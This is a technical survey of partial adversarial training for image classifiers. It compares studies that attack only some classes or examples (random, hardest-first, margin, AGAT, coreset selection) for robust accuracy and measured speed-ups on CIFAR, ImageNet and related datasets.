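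Higher clean accuracy might have explained some of these differences, since a network can't resist an attack on a picture it gets wrong anyway. Losch and colleagues therefore also counted only the pictures each network classified correctly before the attack. The hardest classes still gave the most robustness to the others.

Attacking the hardest classes has less of an advantage on larger datasets. On CIFAR-10, it worked better than attacking randomly chosen classes until eight of the ten classes were attacked. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, the two approaches gave about the same overall robust accuracy, although attacking the hardest classes still made the unattacked classes most robust.

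### Attacking half of the examples

Splitting the data by example works much better than splitting it by class. The table shows Losch and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results when they attacked the highest-entropy images first. The last column uses the pass count for a seven-step attack and leaves out the compute needed to rank the images.

| Attacked fraction (ρ) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy | Speed-up by pass count |
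|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.1% | 91.9% | 4.7 |
| 20% | 59.1% | 91.2% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 63.3% | 90.5% | 2.6 |
| 40% | 64.9% | 89.7% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 66.3% | 89.4% | 1.8 |
| 70% | 67.7% | 89.2% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 68.5% | 89.5% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 69.0% | 89.2% | 1.0 |

The first 5,000 attacked pictures account for 52 points of robust accuracy, the next 20,000 for 14, and the last 25,000 for fewer than three. Attacking half the data recovers 96% of the baseline's robust accuracy, and the curves for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 flatten similarly. But the fractions with the best robustness also save the least computation. The predicted speed-up at 50% is 1.8 times, and a threefold speed-up lowers robust accuracy by about ten points.

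Clean accuracy rises as the attacked subset shrinks, as expected from the mixed objective. It is 2.7 points higher than with full adversarial training when a tenth of the data is attacked, but barely higher when half is. Losch and colleagues tested whether they could trade this gain for robustness by switching to the TRADES loss, with a stronger penalty for smaller subsets. At 10% attacked, robust accuracy rose from 52.1% to 57.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.0%, below the 89.2% of full adversarial training. So part of the robustness lost at small ρ comes from the balance of the loss, and a stronger adversarial term can recover that part, but it amounts to only about five of the 17 points lost.

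Choosing the pictures at random worked about as well as choosing the hardest ones, on all three datasets and at all subset sizes. Choosing the easiest was clearly worse. Results also varied little between random subsets, so a random choice is unlikely to give a much worse result.

The measure of difficulty also seems to matter little. On CIFAR-100, Losch and colleagues compared entropy with two alternatives, one based on how a picture's gradients vary during training and one on the signed variance of the predictions. Robust accuracy for all three measures was between 21.0% and 22.3% with 5,000 attacked pictures, and between 38.0% and 38.8% with 25,000.

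### The ℓ∞ budget

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which most other work uses, the curves have much the same shape, except that robust accuracy fell to 0% when A held the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Losch and colleagues compare this to catastrophic overfitting, which researchers usually associate with single-step attacks. Using ten attack steps instead of seven and a smaller step size of 1/255 reduced the problem but did not remove it. Robust accuracy did not collapse with random or easy subsets of the same size.

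This is a strong argument for choosing examples at random when ρ is small. Random choice loses little or nothing in the ℓ2 experiments and avoids a complete failure in the ℓ∞ ones. Hard examples may do harm even when training attacks every example, since *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that removing them raised robust accuracy.

### Carrying robustness to another task

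An example-level split is a limited test of whether robustness spreads, because test pictures do not belong to A or B, and overall robust accuracy can't show how the network treats pictures like those in B. Losch and colleagues instead used other datasets, in which training had attacked no pictures. They followed the approach of *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), which trains a robust network on one task and then adapts it to a second using only natural pictures. In their version, they replaced the last layer with a small new classifier and trained only that classifier on the second task, keeping the other layers frozen.

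With the default weights, a network trained with attacks on ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and then adapted to CIFAR-10 reached only 8% robust accuracy on the new task. Giving the attacked and clean losses equal total weight raised this to 30%. With ten attacked classes, that means weighting each attacked picture nine times as heavily as a clean one. The best results came from giving the attacked loss twice the total weight of the clean loss when the attacked set was small, rising to ten times as the set grew. Each attacked picture then counts 18 times as much as a clean one for ten attacked classes, but only 1.1 times as much for 90, because attacked pictures already make up most of the data.

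With this weighting, attacking 30% of the source examples matched or nearly matched the baseline of full adversarial training on the source task. This held for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and from ImageNet-200 to Caltech-256 (everyday objects) and Flowers-102 (flower species). In two of these three cases, attacking somewhat more than 30% slightly beat the baseline. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, attacking 10% of CIFAR-100 equaled the baseline, and attacking 30% gave about 22% robust accuracy, compared with 20% for the baseline.

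Full adversarial training on another task transfers only part of its robustness, and the SVHN figures show that the transferred robustness can be low. Matching it therefore doesn't mean that the adapted network is hard to attack. The weights also reduced both clean and robust accuracy on the source-task classes in B, even as robustness on the new task improved. A developer who wants robust features to adapt later would therefore choose different weights from one who wants a good classifier for the original classes.

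Clean accuracy on the new task rose along with robust accuracy, whereas on the source task raising one usually lowers the other. This agrees with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), in which robust networks matched or beat ordinary ones across 12 classification tasks despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet. Attacking randomly chosen examples again worked about as well as attacking the hardest ones first, and it worked consistently better for transfer from ImageNet-200 to Flowers-102.

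The transfer results also hold for a single-step attack. When Losch and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM from a random starting point, clean accuracy was slightly higher and robust accuracy slightly lower, mostly when a small fraction of the data was attacked. Attacking about 30% of the source data was still enough to match the baseline. The speedup is smaller than with PGD, however, since by the pass count, training is only 1.5 times as fast when 30% of the data is attacked as when all of it is.

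### Why would robustness spread at all?

Nobody has established the mechanism. A plausible account starts from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which argues that networks rely on brittle features, patterns that help predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. In its experiments, networks trained on data in which only such features were useful still performed well on ordinary test pictures. The paper also argues that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another because both have learned similar brittle features.

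The extension from different networks to different classes is conjecture. A network computes one set of internal features and uses it for every class. If attacks on cats make a brittle feature unreliable, training should reduce the network's dependence on it, which would also make truck classification more robust if it relied on the same feature. The transfer results fit this account because the new task inherits only the frozen features. If the account is right, robustness should also spread most between classes that look alike, but the car and truck results go against that. The network may use a wider range of features to recognize cats than cars, but Losch and colleagues did not measure which features changed.

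Because random pictures work as well as hard ones, Losch and colleagues doubt that closeness to the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) matters much. They conjecture that the diversity of the attacked pictures matters more. One comparison seems to support them, but it can't separate diversity from class coverage. Attacking 5,000 cats gives 39.0% robust accuracy over all of CIFAR-10, while attacking the 5,000 hardest pictures from the whole dataset gives 52.1%. The second set can include every class, so more test classes benefit from attacks on their own pictures.

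In the single-class runs, each network was more robust on its one attacked class than full adversarial training was (80% against 53% for birds, for instance). This may be partly a bias towards the attacked label. When only birds are attacked, every perturbed picture in training has the label "bird", so the network can lower its loss by predicting "bird" more often for pictures that are hard to classify. That would make it more robust on birds at the expense of similar classes, which would explain why the cat network did so poorly on deer and dogs. This too is conjecture, but if it is right, the single-class results understate how far robust features spread.

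### The missing clock

Losch and colleagues studied whether robustness spreads and report no training times, so the speed-ups in the table above are calculated from pass counts. Those counts omit the passes needed for the ranking. If the ordinary classifier trains for 200 epochs, as the main CIFAR networks did, it adds one pass per example to each epoch of the main run. Scoring all the pictures after every epoch adds about a third of a pass more. At ρ = 0.5 the total rises from 4.5 to 5.8 passes, and the speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1.4. At ρ = 0.1 the speed-up falls from 4.7 to 2.6.

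A developer could reuse one ranking for many runs, as Losch and colleagues' code does when it trains ten networks for each setting, one for each attacked fraction. For a single run, though, choosing examples at random takes no extra computation and performs about as well, so the study's results give little reason to compute the ranking.

*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) measured training time. It attacked only the 30–40% of images whose predicted label changed under random noise or a few added grid lines, and reselected them every four epochs. With FGSM on CIFAR-10, training time fell from 49.7 to 25.1 hours and robust accuracy fell from 86.10% to 85.46%. On MNIST, training time fell from 37.9 to 10.8 minutes.

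Those times are hard to generalise from, because the MNIST speed-up exceeds the twofold limit for single-step attacks. In the paper, FGSM training takes eight to nine times as long as ordinary training, which suggests that the attack was unusually slow and that skipping it therefore saved an unusually large amount of time. The robust accuracies also appear to come from FGSM, at a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, which is a much weaker test than PGD at 8/255.

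### Later tests of random subsets

No independent group appears to have repeated the fixed-split experiments since 2024. Asante and colleagues cite the method but leave it out of their comparison. Two later papers include a random subset as a baseline, which they redraw for each minibatch and attack with an ℓ∞ budget. The table compares this baseline with full adversarial training. The first paper measures robust accuracy with 40-step PGD, and the second uses 50-step PGD. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 small training images in 200 classes.

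| Paper and dataset | ρ | Robust, full | Robust, random | Clean, full | Clean, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, MNIST | 25% | 91.1% | 89.0% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, CIFAR-10 | 25% | 38.0% | 30.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Asante and colleagues, MNIST | 20% | 93.9% | 91.8% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 36.1% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 71.4% |
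| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 20% | 14.2% | 10.2% | 43.5% | 42.3% |
| Asante and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | 20% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 37.2% | 29.0% |

On CIFAR-10, random subsets kept 80% of the baseline's robust accuracy in the first paper and 89% in the second. In the earlier study by Losch and colleagues, hardest-first subsets kept 86% at ρ = 0.2 and 92% at ρ = 0.3, and random subsets did about as well. Attacking a random minority of the data preserved most of the robustness in all three studies, though the share was lowest in the first paper.

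Attacking fewer examples raised clean accuracy in Losch and colleagues' work, as the mixed objective predicts, but clean accuracy fell in all six rows above. Short or poorly tuned training is a likelier cause of the fall than mixed minibatches and batch normalisation, since Losch and colleagues also mixed clean and attacked pictures in their minibatches. Asante and colleagues' full adversarial run on CIFAR-10 took 19 minutes, and its robust accuracy of 36.1% is well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for a wider network under 20-step PGD. Their random subsets were also less robust at ρ = 0.3 than at ρ = 0.2 on all four datasets, which is hard to explain if training went well.

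Results also conflict on whether random choice is as good as an informed one. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* reports that favouring pictures near the decision boundary reached 40.3% on CIFAR-10, ten points above random choice. When Asante and colleagues ran the same rule, it did no better than random choice on CIFAR-10, better on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Both papers use the current network to choose again in every minibatch, whereas Losch and colleagues used a ranking fixed in advance, so neither result directly contradicts theirs.

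## Which examples in a minibatch should be attacked?

The simplest rule attacks a fixed share of every minibatch, whatever pictures it contains. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used it to bring adversarial training to ImageNet. From each minibatch of m = 32 pictures, their program replaced the first k = 16 with adversarial versions and took one training step on the mixture. Training programs normally shuffle the data, so taking the first 16 amounts to choosing at random. The loss was

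$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i\in \text{clean}} L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\in \text{attacked}} L(x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)\Big)$$

with λ = 0.3. The 16 attacked pictures therefore had a combined weight of 4.8 out of 20.8, or 23%.

The attack took one step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. In an appendix, Kurakin and colleagues varied k and tested each network with the same attack. The table shows their results at a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, next to the speed-up predicted from the pass count for a one-step attack.

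| Attacked pictures (k of 32) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the one-step attack | Speed-up by pass count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% | 1.6 |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% | 1.3 |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 1.1 |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% | 1.0 |

Attacking one image in eight gave most of the benefit, and attacking more than half added almost nothing. Kurakin and colleagues chose to attack half of each minibatch to protect accuracy on clean images, not to save time.

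The accuracies in the third column are weak evidence of robustness as researchers now measure it. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the least-likely-class attack over many small steps, a network trained this way kept only 1.5% accuracy at the same budget, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. They also tried training on multi-step attacks, but it didn't help. A year later, Mądry and colleagues succeeded with multi-step training on smaller pictures. But the table does show the pattern that Losch and colleagues found in 2024 with stronger attacks, in which the first few attacked pictures matter most.

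### Choosing after the attack

A more selective rule would attack the pictures from which the network has most to learn. One candidate is the pictures with the highest adversarial loss, but the program has to attack a picture to find out what that loss is. Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, accept this. Their program works through each minibatch as follows:

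1. Attack every picture with 20-step PGD, and keep the clean version as well.
2. Run both versions forward through the network and compute a loss for each.
3. Keep the half with the highest losses, whether clean or attacked.
4. Run the backward half of the training pass for those only, and update the weights.

This shortens the training pass but not the attack. Each picture needs 20 passes for the attack and two for training on both versions. Skipping half of the backward work saves two thirds of a pass, or about 3% of the 22. In a measured run of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, training time fell by 2%, from 20,200 seconds to 19,771. A second version of the rule, which changes the kept share according to the network's accuracy, took 20,161 seconds.

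Mendonça and colleagues also report that the selection favoured attacked versions at first and shifted towards clean ones after a few epochs. A clean majority should be impossible if the attack works. An attack raises the loss on its picture, so whenever a clean version ranks in the top half, the attacked version of the same picture should rank there too. The formula for the score may explain this result. The paper calls it cross-entropy, but as printed it leaves out the network's output for the correct class, so it ranks pictures by the size of the raw outputs, regardless of label. If the code follows the formula, the experiment tested a different rule from the one described in the text.

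Mendonça and colleagues report accuracy only as curves, which show about the same accuracy from keeping half of the versions as from keeping all. When Asante and colleagues ran the rule on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD, it took 24 minutes, compared with 19 for full adversarial training. Keeping 20% of the versions lowered clean accuracy to 44.7%, from 73.9% with full training.

### Distance from the decision boundary

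To save attack time, the program has to predict from the clean picture whether an attack would be useful. An early attempt is Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*. They divide pictures into three groups according to how the current network handles them:

- *outliers*, which the network gets wrong even without an attack;
- *boundary examples*, which it gets right until an attack changes them;
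- *robust examples*, which it gets right even under attack.

They expected the boundary examples to matter most, and tested this on MNIST by leaving one group unattacked and varying the number of attack steps for the other two. Full adversarial training with seven steps reached 90.6% robust accuracy. Without attacks on boundary examples, no setting got above 40%. Without attacks on robust examples, the best setting reached 89.2%. Leaving the outliers unattacked did no harm, and the best result was a point above the baseline. (To sort the pictures, the program ran a ten-step attack on all of them, so this experiment saved no time.)

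Results on CIFAR-10 support a different conclusion about outliers. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, trained a small network with full adversarial training and noted which training pictures it still got wrong, about 13% of them. When they trained the network again with those pictures unperturbed and all the others attacked, robust accuracy dropped sharply. Leaving an equal number of correctly classified pictures unattacked made little difference. A weak attack on the misclassified pictures was enough, though, since single-step FGSM on them gave almost the same robustness as PGD.

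The two experiments used different datasets and chose the unattacked group differently. Wang and colleagues fixed the group for the whole run, so the network never trained on attacked versions of those roughly 6,500 pictures. Hua and colleagues re-sorted the pictures in every minibatch, so a picture left the group as soon as the network learned to classify it. MNIST is also the much easier dataset, so few digits stay in that group for long.

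In practice, Hua and colleagues replace the trial attack with a score computed from the network's ordinary outputs. The score is the variance of the predicted class probabilities, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. The variance is high when one class has nearly all the probability and zero when all classes are equally likely. Examples with negative scores count as outliers. To separate robust examples from boundary examples, they use the share of pictures that survived recent attacks. If 40% survived, roughly the 40% with the highest scores count as robust. Boundary examples get the most attack steps, robust examples fewer and outliers the fewest. Hua and colleagues report training 2.2 times as fast on CIFAR-10 with no loss of clean or robust accuracy. They report this for both TRADES and MART, a loss that Wang and colleagues designed to put extra weight on pictures the network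 gets wrong.

### The margin rule

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* proposes a simpler score for a partial attack. The *margin* of a picture is the network's raw output (logit) for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class:

$$M(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}f_j(x)$$

A positive margin M(x) means the prediction is correct, and a margin near zero means two classes are almost tied. The program gives each picture a weight of 1/(|M(x)| + c), where the small constant c prevents division by zero. It divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the minibatch to get a probability, then samples the pictures to attack with those probabilities.

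Suppose a minibatch holds four pictures with margins of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Ignoring c, their weights are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Dividing by their sum, 3.75, gives probabilities of about 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. With ρ = 0.25, the program attacks one of the four, and it picks the one nearest the boundary more than half the time. Only the ratios between margins matter, so doubling all the network's raw outputs doesn't change the probabilities.

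The weight depends on the size of the margin but not its sign, so the rule treats a badly misclassified picture as if it were safe. If the fourth picture had a margin of −4, the network would be confidently wrong about it, but its chance of being attacked would still be only 0.07. Hua and colleagues also attack such pictures least, but deliberately, using a score that separates them from the robust ones. Evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that skipping misclassified pictures could lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Random drawing reduces the problem because even these pictures are sometimes attacked over a long run.

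Margins are also not very informative while the network is still close to its random initial weights, so the program chooses pictures uniformly at random for the first two epochs.

The same paper tests a second rule, which selects pictures by *gradient alignment*. For each clean picture, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, then the cosine similarity between that gradient and the minibatch average. The similarity is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they conflict. The program sets negative similarities to zero and draws pictures at random in proportion to the resulting values. Four pictures with similarities of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.2 would have probabilities of 0.67, 0.33, 0 and 0.

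Gradient alignment takes more computation than the margin because it needs a separate weight gradient for every image, whereas the margin needs only one forward pass. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million weights, so storing the gradients for 128 images at once would take nearly 6 gigabytes. The reasoning behind the rule is also doubtful, because an image whose gradient points the same way as the average adds little that the rest of the minibatch does not already supply. The gradients also come from clean images, and may point in quite different directions from the gradients of attacked images.

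### Change of output under augmentation

Asante and colleagues object to every rule that scores an image only in its unperturbed form. They argue that a network may classify an image confidently even when the network's outputs change steeply around it. Such an image has a low loss and a large margin, so these rules leave it unattacked, although a small perturbation could change the predicted label.

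A linear approximation makes the point concrete. If an attacker may change each pixel value by up to ε, the margin can fall by about ε times the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient. Call that sum the slope. The smallest change that flips the label is then roughly

$$\varepsilon_{\text{flip}}\approx\frac{|M(x)|}{\lVert\nabla_x M(x)\rVert_1}$$

The predicted label of an image with a margin of 4 and a slope of 200 changes at a perturbation of about 0.02, within the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031). An image with a margin of 1 and a slope of 20 needs a perturbation of 0.05, which exceeds the budget. The margin rule would still attack the second image four times as often as the first.

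Their method, Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training (AGAT), estimates steepness with an altered copy of the picture. For each picture x, the program makes a copy T(x) by some random mixture of flipping, shifting, distorting and erasing a patch, all of which should leave the label unchanged. It runs both through the network and computes

$$s(x)=\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(T(x))\rVert_2}{\lVert x-T(x)\rVert_2+\eta}$$

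where η is a small constant. The score is the change in the raw outputs per unit of change in the picture. The program attacks the 20% or 30% of the minibatch with the highest scores and trains on the others unperturbed.

Two theorems accompany the method. The first proves that for any margin, however large, and any steepness, however great, some classifier has both at the same point. The proof constructs one with two classes. At a point z near the chosen point x₀, its outputs are

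$$f_1(z)=A-n\,\langle z-x_0,u\rangle,\qquad f_2(z)=0$$

where u is a direction of length one. At x₀ the margin is A, and it falls by n for every unit moved along u. With A = 20 and n = 2,000, the loss at x₀ is about two billionths, yet a step of 0.01 along u brings the margin to zero.

This example shows that a large margin does not guarantee stability, but it does not show that trained networks have many such pictures. The constructed classifier is linear, so it is equally steep everywhere and has no unusually unstable region for a selection rule to find. Evidence from trained networks partly counts against such pictures being common. Li and Spratling (2025) found that many training pictures with low vulnerability kept their correct label even under perturbations about 30 times the budget.

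The second theorem states that the score is at most the *local Lipschitz constant*, the steepest rate at which the outputs change anywhere within a given distance of the picture. A high score therefore proves that the network is steep somewhere nearby. A low score does not rule this out, because the altered copy lies in only one direction from the picture, and an attacker would choose a different one.

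The theorem also assumes that the copy lies within that distance. Flipping a photograph or erasing a patch typically changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the copy usually falls well outside the region an attacker can reach. The theorem still holds for a larger region that includes the copy, but a high score may then reflect steepness at points that no permitted attack can reach.

Asante and colleagues also checked the distribution of scores on CIFAR-10. At the sixteenth epoch, the median was 0.24, the 95th percentile 0.52 and the maximum 3.05. At the twelfth, the top 30% included pictures from every class. The scores therefore differ between pictures, and the rule does not concentrate on a few classes. Establishing that high-scoring pictures are the ones that attacks break would require attacking a sample of pictures and comparing the outcomes with their scores.

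In the linear approximation, the margin rule uses only the numerator, the margin, and AGAT uses only the denominator, the slope. AGAT would therefore attack an image with a steep slope even if its margin is large enough to make it safe. Neither study reports a rule based on the ratio.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Both papers test their rules on 18-layer ResNets, with ten-step PGD in training and a budget of 8/255. The first column of results comes from *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, which attacks a quarter of each minibatch and tests with 40-step PGD. The second comes from Asante and colleagues, who attack a fifth and test with 50-step PGD. They ran each setting three times, and the ± values are standard deviations.

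| Rule | Robust accuracy, ρ = 0.25 (PGD-40) | Robust accuracy, ρ = 0.2 (PGD-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | 38.02% | 36.09 ± 0.28% |
| Random | 30.23% | 31.95 ± 0.08% |
| Smallest margin | 40.25% | 31.92 ± 0.79% |
| Gradient alignment | 32.19% | not tested |
| Highest loss | not tested | 29.52 ± 0.16% |
| AGAT | not tested | 38.49 ± 0.25% |

In the first study, the margin rule beat random choice by ten points and full adversarial training by two. Gradient alignment beat random choice by only two points and was six points below full training, so the paper's claim that both rules match full training does not hold on CIFAR-10. In the second study, the margin rule did no better than random choice.

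One likely reason is that the two groups used different rules under the same name. The original rule draws pictures at random with weights, so every picture has some chance of being attacked. Asante and colleagues describe it as a ranking that selects a subset. A strict ranking would attack only the pictures nearest the decision boundary in each minibatch. If the diversity of the attacked pictures matters, as Losch and colleagues suspect, that change alone could remove the benefit.

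The losses may also have differed. The loss that Asante and colleagues give for AGAT puts only a fifth of the weight on the attacked fifth of the minibatch when λ = 1, compared with half in the first paper. If they trained the margin baseline with the AGAT loss too, the attacked pictures had much less influence, so it mattered less which ones were chosen.

The random baseline in the first study looks weak as well. Its clean accuracy was eight points below the margin rule's, although both trained on the same mixture of clean and attacked pictures. The paper reports no repeated runs, so part of the ten-point gap may come from one bad run. But chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap if the study's runs vary as little as those of Asante and colleagues, whose standard deviations on CIFAR-10 were mostly below one point.

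Results on other datasets do not settle the matter. At ρ = 0.2, Asante and colleagues found the following robust accuracies:

| Dataset | Full | Random | Smallest margin | Highest loss | AGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.9% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 10.2% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 18.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.8% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 12.9% |

The margin rule scored almost three points higher than random choice on CIFAR-100 and about three points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, it scored 91.3% against 89.0% for random choice in the first paper, but the two were level here. The evidence for preferring small margins is therefore weak.

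AGAT's advantage is more consistent. It beat random choice on all four datasets by 1.7 to 8.1 points, and the gaps were well above the variation between runs. The published algorithm uses the altered copies only for scoring, so ordinary data augmentation doesn't explain the gain. But the same group ran both the method and its baselines, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments.

### Short runs and untested robustness

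AGAT also beat full adversarial training on three of the four datasets while attacking a fifth as many images. Losch and colleagues found no such advantage on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rose steadily with the fraction of examples attacked. AGAT probably came out ahead because the full training runs it was compared with stopped too early.

Neither paper gives its number of epochs, but the training times reported by Asante and colleagues suggest short runs. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained in 3.25 minutes. If it had trained for 200 epochs, like the main CIFAR networks of Losch and colleagues, each pass through the 50,000 images would have taken less than a second. The snapshots used to study the scores come from epochs 8, 12 and 16, which suggests a run of a few dozen epochs at most. The ordinary network reached 83.5% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for Mądry and colleagues'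 wide network in 2017.

Full adversarial training learns slowly, so its robust accuracy may still be rising when a short run ends. A method that learns faster at first can then have higher robust accuracy, even if it would have lower accuracy after a long run. The share of clean pictures can't be the whole reason for AGAT's early lead, since random choice had the same share and did worse than full training. AGAT's choice of pictures may well speed up early learning, but these runs are too short to show whether it improves the final network.

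In both papers, full adversarial training produces less robust models than it did in earlier work. Their accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 38.0% and 36.1%, is well below Mądry and colleagues' 2017 result and further below the 56.8% peak in Rice and colleagues' 2020 study. The networks and attacks differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain gaps this large. AGAT's best CIFAR-10 figure is also below that of the weakest of the ten leaderboard models that *Auto-ART* draws on, which kept 43.2% accuracy under the harder AutoAttack.

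The tables in both papers also lack AutoAttack results. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* lists 20-step PGD and AutoAttack in its description of the experiments but reports only 40-step PGD. Without AutoAttack results, it is unclear whether a selection rule makes the network harder to fool or only makes PGD's gradients less useful. Croce and Hein showed that this difference can account for tens of percentage points of measured robust accuracy.

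The attack in that paper seems to have been too weak, because the network trained without any attacks kept 11.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD. A working attack at this budget should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero, and Asante and colleagues measured 0.00%. Possible causes include gradients that rounded to zero, a poorly chosen step size or a mistake in scaling the pixel values. If the same fault affected the other results, all of the paper's robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are too high. The ranking of the rules could also be wrong, because a weak attack may miss more perturbations on some networks than on others.

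### Measured times

A partial attack should save a lot of time with these settings, since K = 10 and scoring takes less than one pass. The measured savings are mostly smaller. The last column counts the clean training pass on every picture, the attack passes and the forward computations for scoring. For the first row, it also includes a training pass on each attacked copy, because that method trains on both the clean and attacked versions.

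| Rule and dataset | Full training (minutes) | With the rule (minutes) | Measured speed-up | Speed-up by pass count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin, CIFAR-10 (first study, ρ = 0.25) | 255.62 | 198.53 | 1.29 | 2.7 |
| AGAT, CIFAR-10 (ρ = 0.2) | 18.73 | 16.13 | 1.16 | 3.0 |
| AGAT, CIFAR-100 (ρ = 0.2) | 36.63 | 15.95 | 2.30 | 3.0 |
| AGAT, Tiny-ImageNet (ρ = 0.2) | 230.21 | 114.03 | 2.02 | 3.0 |
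| Smallest margin, CIFAR-10 (Asante and colleagues, ρ = 0.2) | 18.73 | 99.94 | 0.19 | 3.3 |

The drop from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes is a reduction by a factor of 1.29, or 22%, though *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* describes it as nearly twofold. Elsewhere the paper says that adversarial computation falls by half, by a factor of three, and by a factor of 1/ρ, which would be four. Attacking a quarter of the images would save 22% if attacks took up only 30% of full training time, but in Johnson and Rim's timings a ten-step attack took about 83%. Some other part of the program, perhaps the scoring or the handling of small attack batches, must have used up much of the time saved.

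On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 3.25 minutes and attacking every picture took 18.73, so the attacks added about 15.5 minutes. Attacking a fifth of the pictures should add about three minutes, for a total of a little over six. AGAT took 16.13 minutes at that share, which leaves nearly ten for making the altered copies, scoring them and whatever else the program does. Raising the attacked share from 20% to 30% should have added another 1.5 minutes but added only 0.2. Evidently the attack did not limit the speed. The CPU may have spent most of the time preparing altered pictures while the GPU sat idle, or the attack batches may have been too small to keep the GPU busy.

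AGAT's speed-up of 2.30 on CIFAR-100 is inflated by slow baseline runs. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, and Asante and colleagues used the same network for both. AGAT took the same time on each, as expected, but full adversarial training took twice as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training took two and a half times as long. The baselines may have run for more epochs on CIFAR-100, or on a busier machine. Measured against the CIFAR-10 time for full training, AGAT's speed-up on CIFAR-100 would be about 1.17. The speed-up of 2.02 on Tiny-ImageNet can't be checked this way, but it is plausible. Full training there took 3.6 times as long as ordinary training, which limits a partial attack at ρ = 0.2 to a speed-up of about 2.4, before counting the time for scoring.

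The margin baseline took more than five times as long as full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and 403 minutes against 230 on Tiny-ImageNet. The margin rule doesn't require this much time, since a margin needs only one forward computation and AGAT's score needs two. The code for the baseline must have been inefficient, so its times are not evidence that AGAT is faster than margin selection. Asante and colleagues give no time for random choice, which would have shown how much of AGAT's time goes into scoring.

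Scoring examples takes little extra computation when it reuses work that training already does. Hua and colleagues calculate their score from the clean outputs that TRADES and MART already compute, which helps explain why their measured speed-up of 2.2 is larger than most of those above. Their program also varies the length of the attack from image to image, so this figure does not measure the effect of partial attacks alone.

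*Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* (Feng, Fan and Sun, 2025) introduces a newer margin-based rule that starts from single-step training, where there is less attack time to save. It uses the margin to estimate how vulnerable each picture is and filters the data for adversarial training accordingly. The paper reports that the method is up to 76% more efficient than the best single-step methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with higher clean and robust accuracy. If "76% more efficient" means 1.76 times as fast, a partial attack could achieve it by attacking about one picture in seven, provided that scoring took no time. If it means 76% less time, the speed-up is more than fourfold. Partial attacks can at most double the speed of single-step training, so the method would have to leave some pictures out of training altogether.

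## Can a small weighted subset stand in for the whole training set?

Leaving an image out of training avoids both its attack and its training pass, but the remaining images may update the network differently than the whole training set would. Adversarial coreset selection tries to prevent this by choosing and weighting images so that every update is close to the one from the whole set. Dolatabadi and colleagues introduced the method and, in a longer paper, added a convergence proof and experiments with larger networks.

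### Matching the gradient

Gradient descent uses the training data only through the gradient, so two datasets with the same gradient produce the same update. Write φᵢ(θ) for the worst-case loss of picture i, the highest loss that any permitted change to it can cause. The *gradient approximation error* of a subset S with weights γ is

$$\Gamma=\Big\lVert\sum_{i\in V}\nabla\varphi_i(\theta)-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\nabla\varphi_j(\theta)\Big\rVert$$

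where V is the whole training set. An adversarial coreset is a subset, with weights, that makes Γ small.

Suppose the training set has four pictures. Two have the gradient (1, 0) and two have (0, 1), so the total gradient is (2, 2). One picture of each kind, each with a weight of 2, gives 2·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = (2, 2), so half the data reproduces the total with zero error. Two pictures of the same kind can only produce multiples of their shared gradient, so the error is at least 2 whatever the weights. A pair chosen at random has a one in three chance of being two of the same kind.

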